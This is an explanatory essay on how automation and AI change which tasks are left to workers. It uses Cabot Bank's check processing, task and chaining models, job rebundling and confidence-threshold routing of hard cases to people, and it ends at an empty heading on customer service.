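# Which tasks are left to people when AI takes the skilled part of a job

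## Jobs as bundles of tasks, and what would make the remainder worse

Automation rarely takes over a whole job at once. People usually keep some tasks, such as picking items a robot cannot grip, correcting a machine's translation, or judging posts a filter cannot classify with confidence. Economists, sociologists and engineers have disagreed for decades about whether this remaining work is worse than the original job. Automation removes the part that took years to learn from some jobs and only the drudgery from others.

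At Cabot Bank, one of the twenty largest banks in the United States in the 1990s, the main job in deposit processing until the middle of that decade was proof machine operator. An operator received several hundred checks from, say, a supermarket, pulled out the staples and paper clips, turned the checks to face the same way, keyed in the amounts, added them up and compared the total with the deposit slip. If the two did not match, she looked for the mistake. In 1994 the bank introduced cameras that photographed the checks and software that recognized the amounts. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, describes the effects. As late as 1999 the software could identify the amount on only about 57 percent of the photographed checks. People still did everything else, but the bank now divided it among different workers.

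Check preparers removed staples and straightened checks all day for $9.51 an hour, about 5 percent less than the old operators had earned. Keyers typed in the amounts that the software had failed on. The bank paid them bonuses based on their speed and accuracy, which a computer tracked, and the best of them made $13.50. Image balancers looked for mistakes on a screen after 36 hours of classroom training, and earned $11 an hour, about 10 percent more than the operators had. The department went from 67 workers per million checks to 53. Compared with the operators' old job, the preparers' job was worse and the balancers' was better, while the keyers' is hard to judge.

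### What happens when a machine takes a task

Autor later worked out the general idea with Neil Thompson in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), which describes every job as a bundle of tasks. A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as keying an amount, and the bundle is the set of tasks that one job requires of the same worker. A radiologist, for example, reads X-rays, consults with patients, manages staff and documents findings. When automation moves some of a job's tasks to a machine, the ones people still do are the residual tasks.

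An expert task needs more training or knowledge than the average task in the same job. Proofreading is an expert task for an editorial assistant and an inexpert one for a professor, so proofreading software lowers the average expertise needed for the assistant's remaining tasks and raises it for the professor's.

Economists usually analyze this with a task model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed, which Restrepo (2023) sets out in *Automation*. In the model, making anything requires a set of tasks. Making a car, for example, requires designing it, procuring the parts, assembling them and welding them. Each task goes to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. Within a narrowly defined task, workers and machines are perfect substitutes, so a welding robot replaces a welder. Restrepo notes that one can relax this assumption for machines that people have to tend. Automation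 means that a machine becomes able to do a task that only people could do before.

When a machine takes over a task, workers lose it (the displacement effect). The product gets cheaper (the productivity effect), so customers may buy more of it, including the part that people still make. In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) added a third effect, the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines.

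Suppose a deposit department handles 1,000 deposits a day, and each takes three minutes of keying and two minutes of balancing. Labor costs 20 cents a minute and a working day has 500 minutes. Software then takes over the keying for 10 cents a deposit.

| Step | Deposits a day | Human minutes per deposit | People needed | Cost per deposit | Labor's share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | $1.00 | 100% |
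| Software takes the keying (displacement) | 1,000 | 2 | 4 | $0.50 | 80% |
| Lower price brings in more deposits (productivity) | 1,500 | 2 | 6 | $0.50 | 80% |
| Bank adds a one-minute fraud check that only people can do (new task) | 1,500 | 3 | 9 | $0.70 | 86% |

The result depends heavily on what the software costs. At 55 cents a deposit, it would still cost less than a human keyer at 60 cents, so the bank would buy it. But a deposit would cost 95 cents, so hardly any new customers would come, and about four people would have work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like this "so-so" technologies because they are good enough to replace people but not productive enough to make the product much cheaper.

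To estimate the size of the third effect, the creation of new tasks, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at occupations in which many workers held job titles that had not existed before, such as radiology technician in 1990. US employment grew by 17.5 percent from 1980 to 2007, and the extra growth in those occupations accounts for about half of that. They counted the new titles at the start of each decade, which makes it less likely that the growth produced the titles. Their later paper, *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), attributes the slower employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. New tasks also appear inside existing jobs. Social Europe's *Four Decades of Data Reveal a European Workforce Transformed Beyond Recognition* reports that 30 percent of European workers say technology removed some of their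 tasks, and over 40 percent say it added some.

The model leaves out what the work is like. Before the software, each person in the invented department handled 100 deposits a day and spent 200 minutes balancing. Right after it, each of the remaining four handles 250 deposits and balances for the full 500 minutes. That is a better day if balancing is the interesting part, but a much worse one if balancing is exhausting and keying gave people a rest. The table looks the same either way. The basic version of the model also assumes that every employer pays the same wage for the same skill, which leaves no room for bargaining.

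### Ways for the rest to get worse

Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, rates jobs on seven measures: pay, career prospects, skill and discretion, working hours, work intensity, how people treat each other, and physical conditions. For the work left to people after a machine takes over part of a job, it helps to use a slightly different list of six.

The remaining job may need less skill or pay less. The pace may rise, because the employer shortens the time allowed for each case or because the easy cases that used to give some relief have gone. The worker may have less discretion over how to do the work, and the work may put more strain on the body or the mind. The job may also offer less to learn, so that a beginner never gets to the point where the old job used to lead. Cabot's check preparers lost on skill, on pay and presumably on learning, since there is little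 to learn from handling staples. Its fastest keyers got the best hourly pay in the department, but a computer measured every check they keyed.

The word "deskilling" covers two of these losses, which people often confuse. A job is deskilled when it comes to need less skill, as the preparer's did, while a worker is deskilled when an ability fades from disuse. Workers can lose an ability that their job still formally requires, such as the ability to step in on the rare day the machine fails, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

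A job can improve in one respect while getting worse in another, and this has happened across whole countries. In Britain, *Are Skill Requirements Still Rising?*, by Davies, Felstead and colleagues, reports that 46 percent of workers in 2024 said they would need a graduate-level qualification to get their current job, up from 20 percent in 1986. Training also increased, with 78 percent having had some in the previous year, 15 points more than in 2017. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, uses the same series of surveys to measure discretion, based on how much influence employees said they had over how hard they worked, which tasks they did, how they did them and to what standard. The share with significant influence fell from 44 percent in 2012 to 34 percent in 2024. Across the EU, Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* also found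 better use of skills and more training, but less chance for workers to influence collective work processes or apply their own ideas.

These surveys cover everyone at work, so they don't directly show the effect of automation. The skill figure reflects only what employers ask for when hiring, and they may ask for a degree because many applicants have one. The share of British workers whose type of work took more than six months of training was 33 percent in 2024, almost unchanged from 32 percent in 1986. Still, the combination of more demanding work and less control over it is worrying. Gallie and colleagues cite research in which, under high work intensity, people with little control over their jobs had on average a 30 percent higher risk of cardiac illness than people with a lot of control.

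### Where the worry comes from

The best-known statement of the pessimistic case is Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). It argues that managers since Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch, set out to separate the planning of work from its execution for two reasons. Workers who alone know how to do a job can also decide how fast to do it. And when a job mixes hard and easy tasks, the employer has to pay the skilled wage for all of it, so it is cheaper to split the job, which machines make easier, and hire lower-paid workers for the easy parts.

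The second reason fits the preparers in Cabot's deposit processing almost perfectly, but it fits the image balancers badly, because the bank put the problem-solving into their job and paid more for it. Braverman's critics have also objected that he underrated workers' resistance and measured everyone against the old craftsman, though most people a century earlier had not been craftsmen. Restrepo suggests in a review that the pattern changed over time. Spinning and weaving machines took tasks from skilled artisans, whereas robots and office software took them from workers in the middle of the pay scale.

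A second source is human factors, the engineering discipline concerned with how people work with machines. Its specialists criticized what they call the leftover principle, under which the designer automates everything that can be automated and gives people whatever remains. Nobody has then designed the human job. Its tasks have nothing in common except that a machine could not do them, and they may add up to hours of watching with a few moments of panic in between. Braverman's explanation depends on a manager who wants cheaper labor or more control, but the leftover principle can produce a bad job just because the designer was thinking about something else. An employer can correct that more readily because it has less to give up.

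The newest of the three is *Ghost Work* (2019) by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri. They studied people who label images, check identities and review posts through online platforms, mostly unseen by customers who think software is doing the work. Gray and Suri argue that this kind of work will persist, because each step in automation exposes something new that machines can't do yet and creates demand for people who can. Once machines can do it, the work shifts to the next thing they can't. In the task model, these are new tasks, which are supposed to help workers. But while Acemoglu and Restrepo's historical examples are engineers, machinists and managers, the people in *Ghost Work* earn a piece rate, a fixed sum per item, often without any company acknowledging that it employs them. So the number of new tasks is not much of a guide to how workers fare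 unless we also know what kind of jobs those tasks become part of.

### The case for a better remainder

Many people expect the reverse, that machines will take the tedious part of a job and leave the part worth doing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in May 2026 that if AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent can grow to fill the day and the worker becomes far more productive. The economist Joshua Gans explains when this would happen in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents has more time for the client's strategy, and if strategy gets better with attention, the service improves. If it also gets cheaper, more clients may come. But the lawyers may instead have less to do, and then a firm needs fewer of them. Gans adds that payroll records may not show the change in either direction, because a job's hours and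 wage can stay the same while its content changes completely.

At Cabot Bank, the clerks in exceptions processing dealt with bounced checks, stop-payment orders and doubtful signatures, and they spent much of the day searching boxes for the right piece of paper. Check images ended the searching. The vice president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs," and managers asked the clerks which parts of the work irritated them. Each clerk ended up handling every kind of problem for a given set of accounts, and most moved up a pay grade after training. The department also shrank from 650 workers to 470, through attrition rather than layoffs. It is hard to argue that the work got worse for those who stayed. However, about two-thirds of the productivity gain came from reorganizing the work, which the bank began before the cameras arrived, so the technology explains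 only part of the improvement.

In its June survey of about 9,700 users of its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) found that just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs, and 57 percent felt it had already made their skills more valuable. This is weak evidence about work in general, because about 30 percent of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers. Anthropic says the answers cannot rule out that skills are eroding. Respondents also largely choose for themselves which tasks to hand over, and most people choose the boring ones, whereas a check preparer had no such choice.

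### Which part goes

Automation can take either the easier or the harder part of a job, though both camps tend to assume they know which it will be. Autor and Thompson compare two clerical jobs that were similar forty years ago. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with complicated reconciliations. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and price calculations, which had been the hard part, leaving inventory clerks to count and stock shelves. Computers automated routine work in both jobs, but the effects on pay were opposite.

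Anthropic's January Economic Index report (2026) considered what would be left of each occupation if every task that people bring to Claude were removed. The researchers estimated how many years of schooling each task requires. The average was 13.2 years for all tasks in the economy and 14.4 for those that appeared in Claude conversations, so the remaining work would require less schooling on average. Travel agents, for example, would lose itinerary planning but still print tickets and collect payments. The effect would be reversed for property managers, who would lose record-keeping but still handle negotiations.

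The exercise is crude. People who use Claude for a task may still do it themselves, and schooling is a poor measure of expertise. Connecting circuit breakers, for example, takes an electrician's expertise but scores low on schooling. The data are also from November 2025, and more capable models will have changed the list since. Still, the exercise suggests that AI is not especially likely to take over the drudgery first.

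Three trades show the possibilities in more detail, because machines already do a large share of the work in each. In many warehouses, robots bring the shelves to a worker who stands still and picks out the items. In translation, software produces a draft and the translator corrects it, which is called post-editing. In content moderation, the policing of what people post online, software settles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person.

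## How employers choose which tasks stay with people and regroup them into jobs

In the task model, employers give each task to whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) applies this rule to AI. The machine's output also has to be good enough, or the firm has to include the cost of the machine's mistakes in the comparison.

An employer may keep people on a task that a machine does faster, simply because people cost less. Suppose a machine rents for $60 an hour and a clerk earns $15. The machine keys 1,200 checks an hour and the clerk 200, so a check costs 5 cents by machine and 7.5 cents by hand. The machine also settles 12 disputed deposits an hour to the clerk's 6, but each dispute costs $5 by machine and $2.50 by hand. The employer therefore gives the checks to the machine and leaves the disputes to the clerk. If the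 clerk's wage rose above $30 an hour, the disputes would go to the machine too. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) shows formally that people can keep work even where AI is more productive at every task, because only relative prices matter.

The rule treats each task separately, as if giving one to a machine had no effect on the tasks before and after it. It also covers only whether a person or a machine does each task, so the employer still has to group the human tasks into jobs.

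### Why a step that people do better can go to AI

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a fixed sequence of steps, which most economists call tasks. A person can do a step by hand, AI can do it and a person can check the result, or AI can do it and pass the result unchecked to the next AI step. A chain is a run of AI steps that ends with a human check.

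When AI does a single step, the worker spends time giving the instructions and checking what comes back, and she repeats this until the AI gets it right. If one attempt takes 20 minutes of her time and the AI succeeds 80 percent of the time, the step costs her 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 minutes on average. In a chain she checks only the last step, but all the steps have to succeed, so their success rates multiply:

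*expected time for a chain = time to check the last step ÷ (success rate of the first step × success rate of the second × …)*

The paper uses the example of a data scientist whose work has five steps. The minutes and success rates below are invented.

| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes per AI attempt, including the check | AI success rate | Expected minutes with AI | Cheaper on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
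| 1. Define the business question | 30 | 40 | 50% | 80 | Person |
| 2. Find and fetch the data | 60 | 20 | 90% | 22 | AI |
| 3. Build the analysis | 40 | 30 | 60% | 50 | Person |
| 4. Draft the report | 60 | 20 | 80% | 25 | AI |
| 5. Present the findings | 30 | AI cannot do it | | | Person |

Under the simple rule, the person does steps 1, 3 and 5, and the whole sequence takes 147 minutes of her time. If AI instead does steps 2, 3 and 4 as one chain, it succeeds 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 43 percent of the time, so the chain takes 20 ÷ 0.43, or about 46 minutes. Those three steps took 87 minutes before, so the total falls to 106 minutes. Step 3, the analysis, goes to AI even though the person is better at it, because doing it herself would split the chain in two and add another check. Extending the chain to step 1 would not save time, since the AI fails at that step too often.

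In Demirer and colleagues' numerical example, AI succeeds at the middle step only 30 percent of the time, but the chain still takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 under the simple rule.

The saving depends on the model's assumptions that checking the report takes 20 minutes, whether the AI only drafted it or also fetched the data and built the analysis, and that the check catches every failure. Demirer and colleagues note that a small extra cost for each added step would not change the logic. But in the example, the chain becomes worse than the simple rule once the check takes more than about 38 minutes. Finding an error in someone else's analysis from the finished report alone could easily take that long. An employer who allows only 20 minutes will see the saving immediately but won't discover the missed errors until later.

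The data scientist still defines the question and presents the findings, but she now checks a report instead of doing the analysis. Under the simple rule, she would have kept the analysis, the step that probably took the most training.

### Order and thresholds

How much work stays with people also depends on where the steps that AI does badly fall in the sequence. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The firm chains the two good steps if they are next to each other, but it uses no AI if good and bad steps alternate, because no chain is worth forming. So two occupations in which AI can do the same share of the work may change by very different amounts.

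It also means that change can come in jumps. In another of their examples, a firm has one step that is easy for AI and one that is hard. On a scale of AI quality from 0 to 1, the firm uses no AI below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easy step and a person checks it. Just above 0.92, the firm chains the two steps, so AI does both and the worker no longer does the hard one. The tools could improve for years with little effect on a worker's job, and then she could lose several steps in one reorganization.

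In a chaining model, a person can lose a step she does better than AI. But Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, shows that workers may also keep tasks that AI could do well, because doing one task can make a person better at related ones. A lawyer who reads the documents herself, for example, may argue the case better. When tasks are related in this way, automating the first few has little effect on output, and the large gain comes when the machine takes over the rest.

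### The evidence for chains

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know whether AI could do each step, whether people already used AI for it, and where it came in the sequence. They used human annotators' ratings of what AI could do and Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do. Their list of steps came from O\*NET, the US government's catalog of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. O\*NET does not list tasks in sequence, so they had a language model order them. They also used a second catalog, in which practitioners listed 13,482 steps of 525 business processes in the order they perform them.

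AI steps cluster. In O\*NET, the average run of neighboring AI steps was 1.45 steps long, longer than in typical random reshufflings of the same data. In the business processes, the average was 1.16. Most AI steps still stand alone, but the data on AI use are from 2025, and the model predicts longer runs as AI gets more reliable.

In a comparison of similar steps in different occupations, a step was 11 percentage points more likely to go to AI if the step right before or after it did. Part of that gap reflects differences between kinds of occupation, and within the same kind it was about 5 points. That is still sizable, since people use AI for only 13 percent of all steps. Whether AI did a step two places away made no difference.

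The prediction about order got mixed support. In the business processes, where the order of steps is recorded, AI did less of the work when the steps it could do were more scattered, even when their share was the same. In O\*NET, the effect was too small to tell from zero. Demirer and colleagues think the language model's ordering may be too rough to show the effect. That is plausible, but the result would look the same if the effect were weak in most occupations.

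These are all associations. Someone who opens a chatbot for one step may use it for the next out of habit, which would also produce clusters. The model also describes an employer minimizing costs, while the data mostly show individuals deciding when to ask Claude for help.

### Where one job ends and the next begins

So far the worker's job has kept its boundaries. Given more time, an employer can redraw them, and Demirer and colleagues have a formula for what each job then costs:

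*wage bill per unit of output = (total skill the job needs) × (time spent on its tasks + time spent handing the work on)*

One way to model a job is to measure each skill by the wage it commands and add up the skills of all the tasks. The worker gets the full rate for every minute, including the minutes that need little skill. A professor, for example, earns a professor's pay while wiping the board. The university could hire someone cheaper for that, but calling them in during the lecture would cost more than it saved. Splitting work into narrower jobs therefore lowers wage costs but adds the cost of hand-offs between workers.

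With the AI chain in place, the data scientist still defines the question (30 minutes), checks the AI's report (46 minutes) and presents (30 minutes). Suppose the skills for these tasks are worth $25, $15 and $10 an hour, so one person who does all three earns $50 an hour. Suppose also that handing the work to a colleague takes two hours after the question is defined and one hour after the report is checked. AI might halve both times by writing the summaries and notes the colleague needs.

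| Job design | Cost with slow hand-offs | Cost with hand-offs twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| One person does everything | $89 | $89 |
| One person defines and checks, another presents | $96 | $76 |
| One person defines, another checks and presents | $94 | $69 |
| Three people, one part each | $94 | $62 |

When hand-offs are slow, the employer wants one broad job at $50 an hour. When they are fast, it wants three narrow jobs, the worst of which pays $10 an hour. The job breaks up simply because AI has made it easier to pass work along, even though AI is no better at the five steps in between.

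The theory does not predict whether employers will merge tasks into broader jobs or split them into narrower ones. When AI reduces the skill and time a job requires, a broad job contains less idle skill, which favors merging. But hand-offs become faster, and lower wages make the time spent on them less expensive, which favors splitting. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this and have not tested this part of the model, because too little time has passed for firms to reorganize. The formula probably also exaggerates the gain from splitting, because it adds up skills as if they never overlapped. Someone who can define a business question, for example, usually knows a good deal about presenting the answer.

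### Merging the surviving tasks or splitting them

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, studies the same choice with a different rule for pay. Tasks are ranked by expertise, and a job's wage depends only on its most expert task. Adding easier tasks to a job does not raise its wage, but it takes up the worker's expensive time. If the tasks are split between jobs, whoever receives the work has to reconstruct what came before.

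If the data scientist's wage depended only on her most expert task, one person could do everything for $25 an hour. The broad job would then cost $44 instead of $89, making it the cheapest of the four designs even with fast hand-offs. Which design an employer prefers therefore depends heavily on whether pay rises with the range of tasks in a job or only with the hardest one.

In Gans's model, a machine splits a job when the machine's interfaces are standardized, so that anyone can pick up its output, as with software that turns a photographed check into a number. A machine tends to widen a job when operating it takes knowledge that only the current worker has. For example, a drafting tool might need instructions from the lawyer who knows the client. AI can also change how tasks are grouped into jobs without automating any of them, as in the last table, because less context gets lost when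 work passes between people.

Gans finds that rules forbidding an employer to split a job can preserve the top job but eliminate the less expert job whose holder used to do the automated task. A hospital that has to keep the senior role whole, for instance, may have the senior person run the new machine and no longer need the assistant.

Redrawn jobs also make it harder to measure how AI affects pay. Most studies calculate each occupation's exposure to AI from the tasks it had before AI, then look at whether wages rose or fell in the more exposed occupations. Gans argued in an earlier version of the paper that this method can give an effect with the wrong sign. Suppose AI lowers pay by 4 percent wherever an employer leaves a job alone, but in the most exposed occupations employers also split the job, and the specialists who stay earn 10 percent more for their specialty. Researchers who treat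 the job as unchanged will find that exposure raised pay by about 6 percent. They will have attributed to AI the effect of the redesign, which another employer might have done differently or not at all.

If employers instead merge tasks into broad roles, the error can run in the opposite direction, and Gans concludes that its direction has to be determined from data on how the jobs changed. The abstract of the current version drops the claim about the error's direction but keeps the claim that wages follow changes in a job's most expert task, which old occupational categories would miss. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and consults with physicians while someone in a separate technical role looks after the software. Once AI reads the images, Gans writes in the essay on the last ten percent, the hospital could combine consultation with oversight of the AI or give them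 to two specialists.

There is little direct evidence on which of these approaches employers take. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) draws on a distinction by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu between weak and strong bundles of tasks. AI can take one task out of a weak bundle and leave the person a narrower job, but the tasks in a strong bundle depend on each other so much that the job stays whole.

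### Automating the work people like

An employer may also have reason to automate a task because workers enjoy it, according to *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026). Some people enjoy part of their work enough to spend unpaid time on it, such as a software engineer who keeps refining a tool long after it is good enough. Under an hourly contract, the employer can specify a minimum of paid time for each task but can't stop the engineer from doing more. If the employer wants less of the task done than the engineer chooses to do, it can solve the problem by giving the task to a machine.

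Gans calls this a containment motive. It adds to the ordinary reasons for automating, so an employer can give a machine an enjoyable task that the cost comparison alone would have left with a person. The unpaid time doesn't save the employer money, because the wage bill is the same wherever both kinds of hourly contract could produce the same division of time. The motive disappears if the employer can pay a salary for a complete package that sets the tasks and how much of each the worker does, which makes it less relevant to many professionals. The paper presents a model, with no estimate of how often employers act this way.

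The companies that build the machines may have a similar bias. In *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans 2026), a developer sets its price against the cost of having a person do the task. People accept lower pay for meaningful work, and an invention can take away some of that meaning. Human labor then becomes a less attractive alternative, so the developer can charge more. It may therefore prefer to automate a meaningful task over a better-paid one. By contrast, the more familiar idea is that employers automate well-paid tasks to save on wages.

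Employers don't know exactly which tasks their workers prefer, and this can protect workers from some of the effects of automation. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) models a firm with two kinds of task and workers who privately know which they mind less. The firm has to keep everyone's workload tolerable, so it offers a choice of assignments that reveals workers' preferences. If preferences vary little, automating one task makes labor on the other cheaper, and workers generate less surplus for the firm. If preferences vary a lot, automation can make labor on the other task more expensive and workers more valuable to the firm, and some groups end up with more of both tasks. The basic version of the model holds wages fixed, so those groups may not welcome the extra work.

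### One bank, two departments

Cabot Bank offers something close to a natural experiment on these choices. Deposit processing, on the first floor, and exceptions processing, on the second, had the same vice president and got the same check cameras. Yet deposit processing split its main job, while exceptions processing merged several. Autor, Levy and Murnane studied the change through 25 interviews over 15 months, about ten hours of observation in each department, and the bank's records of wages and productivity.

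Before the bank had cameras, each additional worker who handled a check meant moving the paper again. The researchers suspect that this is why one operator had done everything from removing staples to finding errors. Once any clerk could call up an image on a screen, hand-offs took almost no effort, and the bank followed the equipment vendor's standard template for dividing the work. The same thing happened to the data scientist's job when hand-offs got faster. Images could also be sent long distances. Another bank, SunTrust, was already sending check images from many sites to a center near Atlanta for keying, and the researchers expected some of this work to move abroad.

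Under the old division of labor upstairs, each clerk specialized in one type of problem, such as overdrafts, stop-payment orders or signatures. If a customer short of cash wrote several checks and then tried to stop them, one check could go to three clerks, each of whom had to find the same paper check and saw only part of the problem. The bank sometimes charged the customer both a stop-payment fee and an overdraft fee by mistake, and no single person could sort it out. One manager recalled that "people checked their brains at the door." About 30 percent of the staff left every year.

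In focus groups, the clerks agreed that the bank should divide the work by customer account instead of by type of problem. Managers accepted this and gave everyone 80 hours of training. They had planned the new arrangement with the cameras in mind, and were surprised by how much it helped without them. By the end of 1995, 530 people, still working with paper, handled the 65,000 daily exceptions that had taken 650 people before.

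Images made hand-offs easier on both floors, so that alone cannot explain why only the first floor split its jobs. In Demirer and colleagues' terms, how hard a hand-off is depends on where in the work it falls. A keyer can read an amount without knowing anything about the rest of the deposit, but a clerk deciding on an overdraft needs to know whether the customer has tried to stop the check. Once the paper was gone, the tasks in deposit processing formed a weak bundle, while the exceptions on one account formed a strong one.

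This limits how much of the difference managers' choices can explain. But managers did have a choice upstairs. According to a Cabot manager, some other banks with check imaging kept their exceptions clerks specialized. Cabot could have reorganized years earlier, when check volumes were already rising, but its managers said they had been too busy absorbing the banks they had bought. The vice president's wish for more interesting jobs and the clerks' own advice also shaped the design. Autor, Levy and Murnane describe nothing similar downstairs, where the template came from the vendor and federal rules on returning paper checks constrained the process.

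Some of the better jobs went to a different kind of worker. Average pay upstairs rose from $10.64 an hour to $13.50 after inflation, and the pay range within grades widened. Managers then changed how they hired. They asked applicants to describe problems they had solved and had several supervisors approve each applicant. They found that the new process favored college graduates, whom the department had not recruited before. High school graduates had held almost all of the 180 positions that disappeared. Because the positions were cut through attrition, existing clerks were not laid off, but later high school graduates had fewer openings to apply for, and those openings were harder to get.

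The study covers a single bank, so it can't show how common either outcome is. The departments did different work under different rules, and nobody assigned job designs to them at random, so the study can't separate the effect of managers' preferences from that of the tasks themselves. Its evidence about other banks is mostly secondhand. Pay may have risen partly because of the wider labor market. The researchers also could not tell whether both ways of organizing exceptions would survive or competition would eventually force every bank into the cheaper one. In that case, managers' wish for more interesting jobs would have mattered for only a few years.

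## Why the cases passed to people are harder than average

Employers also divide the cases within a single task between software and people. At Cabot Bank, software read the amounts on some checks, and keyers handled the ones it could not read. No manager chose which checks went to the keyers.

Today the division usually depends on a score. For each case, the system gives an answer and a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The system settles the cases that score above a threshold chosen by the employer and sends the rest to a person. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes this method formally and uses the term "coverage" for the share of cases the system settles. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) analyzes the use of two thresholds for yes-or-no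 decisions. For instance, a content filter might score how likely each post is to break the rules, delete posts with very high scores, leave up those with very low ones and send the rest to a moderator.

Low confidence scores tend to go to cases that people also find slow. A system that has learned from past cases gives its highest scores to common ones. It gives lower scores when a case is unusual, information is missing or two answers are plausible, and people have to think about those cases too. The match is far from perfect, though, because software may fail to read a crumpled check that a keyer can enter in one second.

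### Moving the threshold

Suppose a department gets 1,000 cases a day. A person would need one minute each for 800 of them, four minutes each for 100, and eight minutes each for the other 100. The system is most confident about 600 of the one-minute cases and gets 3 of them wrong. It is a little less confident about the other 200 one-minute cases and gets 10 wrong. It is less confident again about the four-minute cases, where it gets 20 wrong, and least confident about the eight-minute cases.

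| Threshold | Cases passed to people | Average minutes per case | Human minutes a day | Mistakes in the cases the system settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | |
| 0.95 | 400 | 3.5 | 1,400 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 6 | 1,200 | 13 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 8 | 800 | 33 |

When an AI system needs less confidence to decide a case itself, people get fewer but harder cases, and more of the system's mistakes go uncaught. A better system would send people fewer cases without the extra mistakes, but those cases would still be the hard ones.

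The choice of confidence threshold can leave people with most cases or only a few. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a system that classifies flaws in industrial surfaces, used a threshold of 0.90 on 270 test images and sent 237 of them to human review. It classified the other 33 correctly, though with so few images its true accuracy above the threshold could be as low as 89 percent. An inspector would still see most of the ordinary cases. In a pilot of an IT support system, *VIGIL* (2026) estimated that self-service could resolve 39 percent of cases with high confidence and another 43 percent with medium confidence. Support staff would get 61 percent of cases if the company accepted only high confidence, and 18 percent if it also accepted medium confidence.

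An employer finds the best threshold by weighing the expected cost of the system's mistakes against the cost of human review, including reviewers' mistakes. This calculation treats reviewers' time only as a cost, so 200 six-minute cases count the same as 1,200 one-minute cases. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) models a company that decides how good a chatbot to build and how many agents to employ. In the model, the company spends more on the chatbot as agents' wages rise. If that is right, the hardest queues should appear where agents' wages are high.

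### Eighty percent of the cases, 40 percent of the work

At a threshold of 0.80, the system takes over 800 of the 1,000 cases, or 80 percent. But these are the one-minute cases, so people save only 800 of the 2,000 minutes, or 40 percent. Checking one in ten of the cases the system settled adds 80 minutes, which brings people's work to 1,280 minutes a day. Those checks would find one or two of the 13 mistakes.

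If each worker can spend 400 minutes a day on cases, the department used to need five people and now needs a little over three. A manager who cuts staff in line with the number of cases will keep one. ICMI, an industry body for contact centers, warns that most workforce planning still cuts headcount in line with volume.

The effect on pay can be worse. The cases people settle now take six minutes on average, up from two. If the company pays 50 cents a case, a worker who used to finish 30 cases an hour and earn $15 now finishes 10 and earns $5. The rate would have to triple to $1.50 to keep her hourly pay at $15. The employer has a reason to delay that increase, because its daily bill for these cases falls from $500 to $100 at the old rate, but only to $300 at $1.50. Half of the $400 saving at the old rate comes from cutting workers' hourly pay. Translators who are paid by the word to correct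 machine drafts can face a similar problem, as can warehouse workers who have an hourly target and get the items that robots fail to pick.

An hourly wage prevents the pay cut. But if the company keeps its two-minute target, the same worker will look three times too slow.

### When automation adds work

Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, turns this arithmetic into a general condition. The paper is about the reviews that a company's legal, security and other specialists carry out before it buys or builds software, but the accounting fits any queue:

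*human hours after ÷ human hours before = (exceptions' share of the old work × how long they take now compared with before) + (other cases' share of the old work × fraction of that work people still do) + corrections + upkeep*

Corrections and upkeep are measured as fractions of the old hours, and the formula assumes the old process needed no upkeep. Human hours fall only if the sum stays below 1. In the example, the sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, or 1,280 of the old 2,000 minutes.

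The exceptions make up 60 percent of the work because the system passes the slow cases to people. If it passed cases to them at random, people would handle about 20 percent of both the cases and the work. Canale shows that the gap between the two shares depends on how closely a case's chance of being an exception tracks the time it takes. A company can measure this before it changes anyone's job by applying the routing rule to old cases with recorded handling times.

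You can't tell from old records whether exceptions will take longer after automation. Suppose the handover adds three minutes to each exception, because the worker has to read what the system already did and undo some of it. The 200 exceptions then take 1,800 minutes, or 1,880 with the checks. If correcting each of the system's 13 mistakes takes another ten minutes, the total is 2,010 minutes, slightly more human work than the department did before it automated 80 percent of its cases.

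Canale gives a larger illustration, in which reviews would occupy 140 full-time staff. In every scenario people keep the same 23 percent of cases, which account for 47 percent of the work. If exceptions take half as long as before and nothing needs correcting, 44 people are enough. If exceptions take 50 percent longer, checks are heavier, and there are corrections and upkeep to do, the company needs 169. Small queues are especially risky because upkeep takes about the same time however few cases there are. For one type of review with five cases a month, human work rises from 120 hours to 174, mostly because of 66 hours of upkeep.

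Canale's figures are all hypothetical, and the paper's tests of AI models also use synthetic projects. They show that the share of cases a system settles is not enough to tell whether human work rises or falls, but they don't show how often it rises in practice.

### Evidence from customer service

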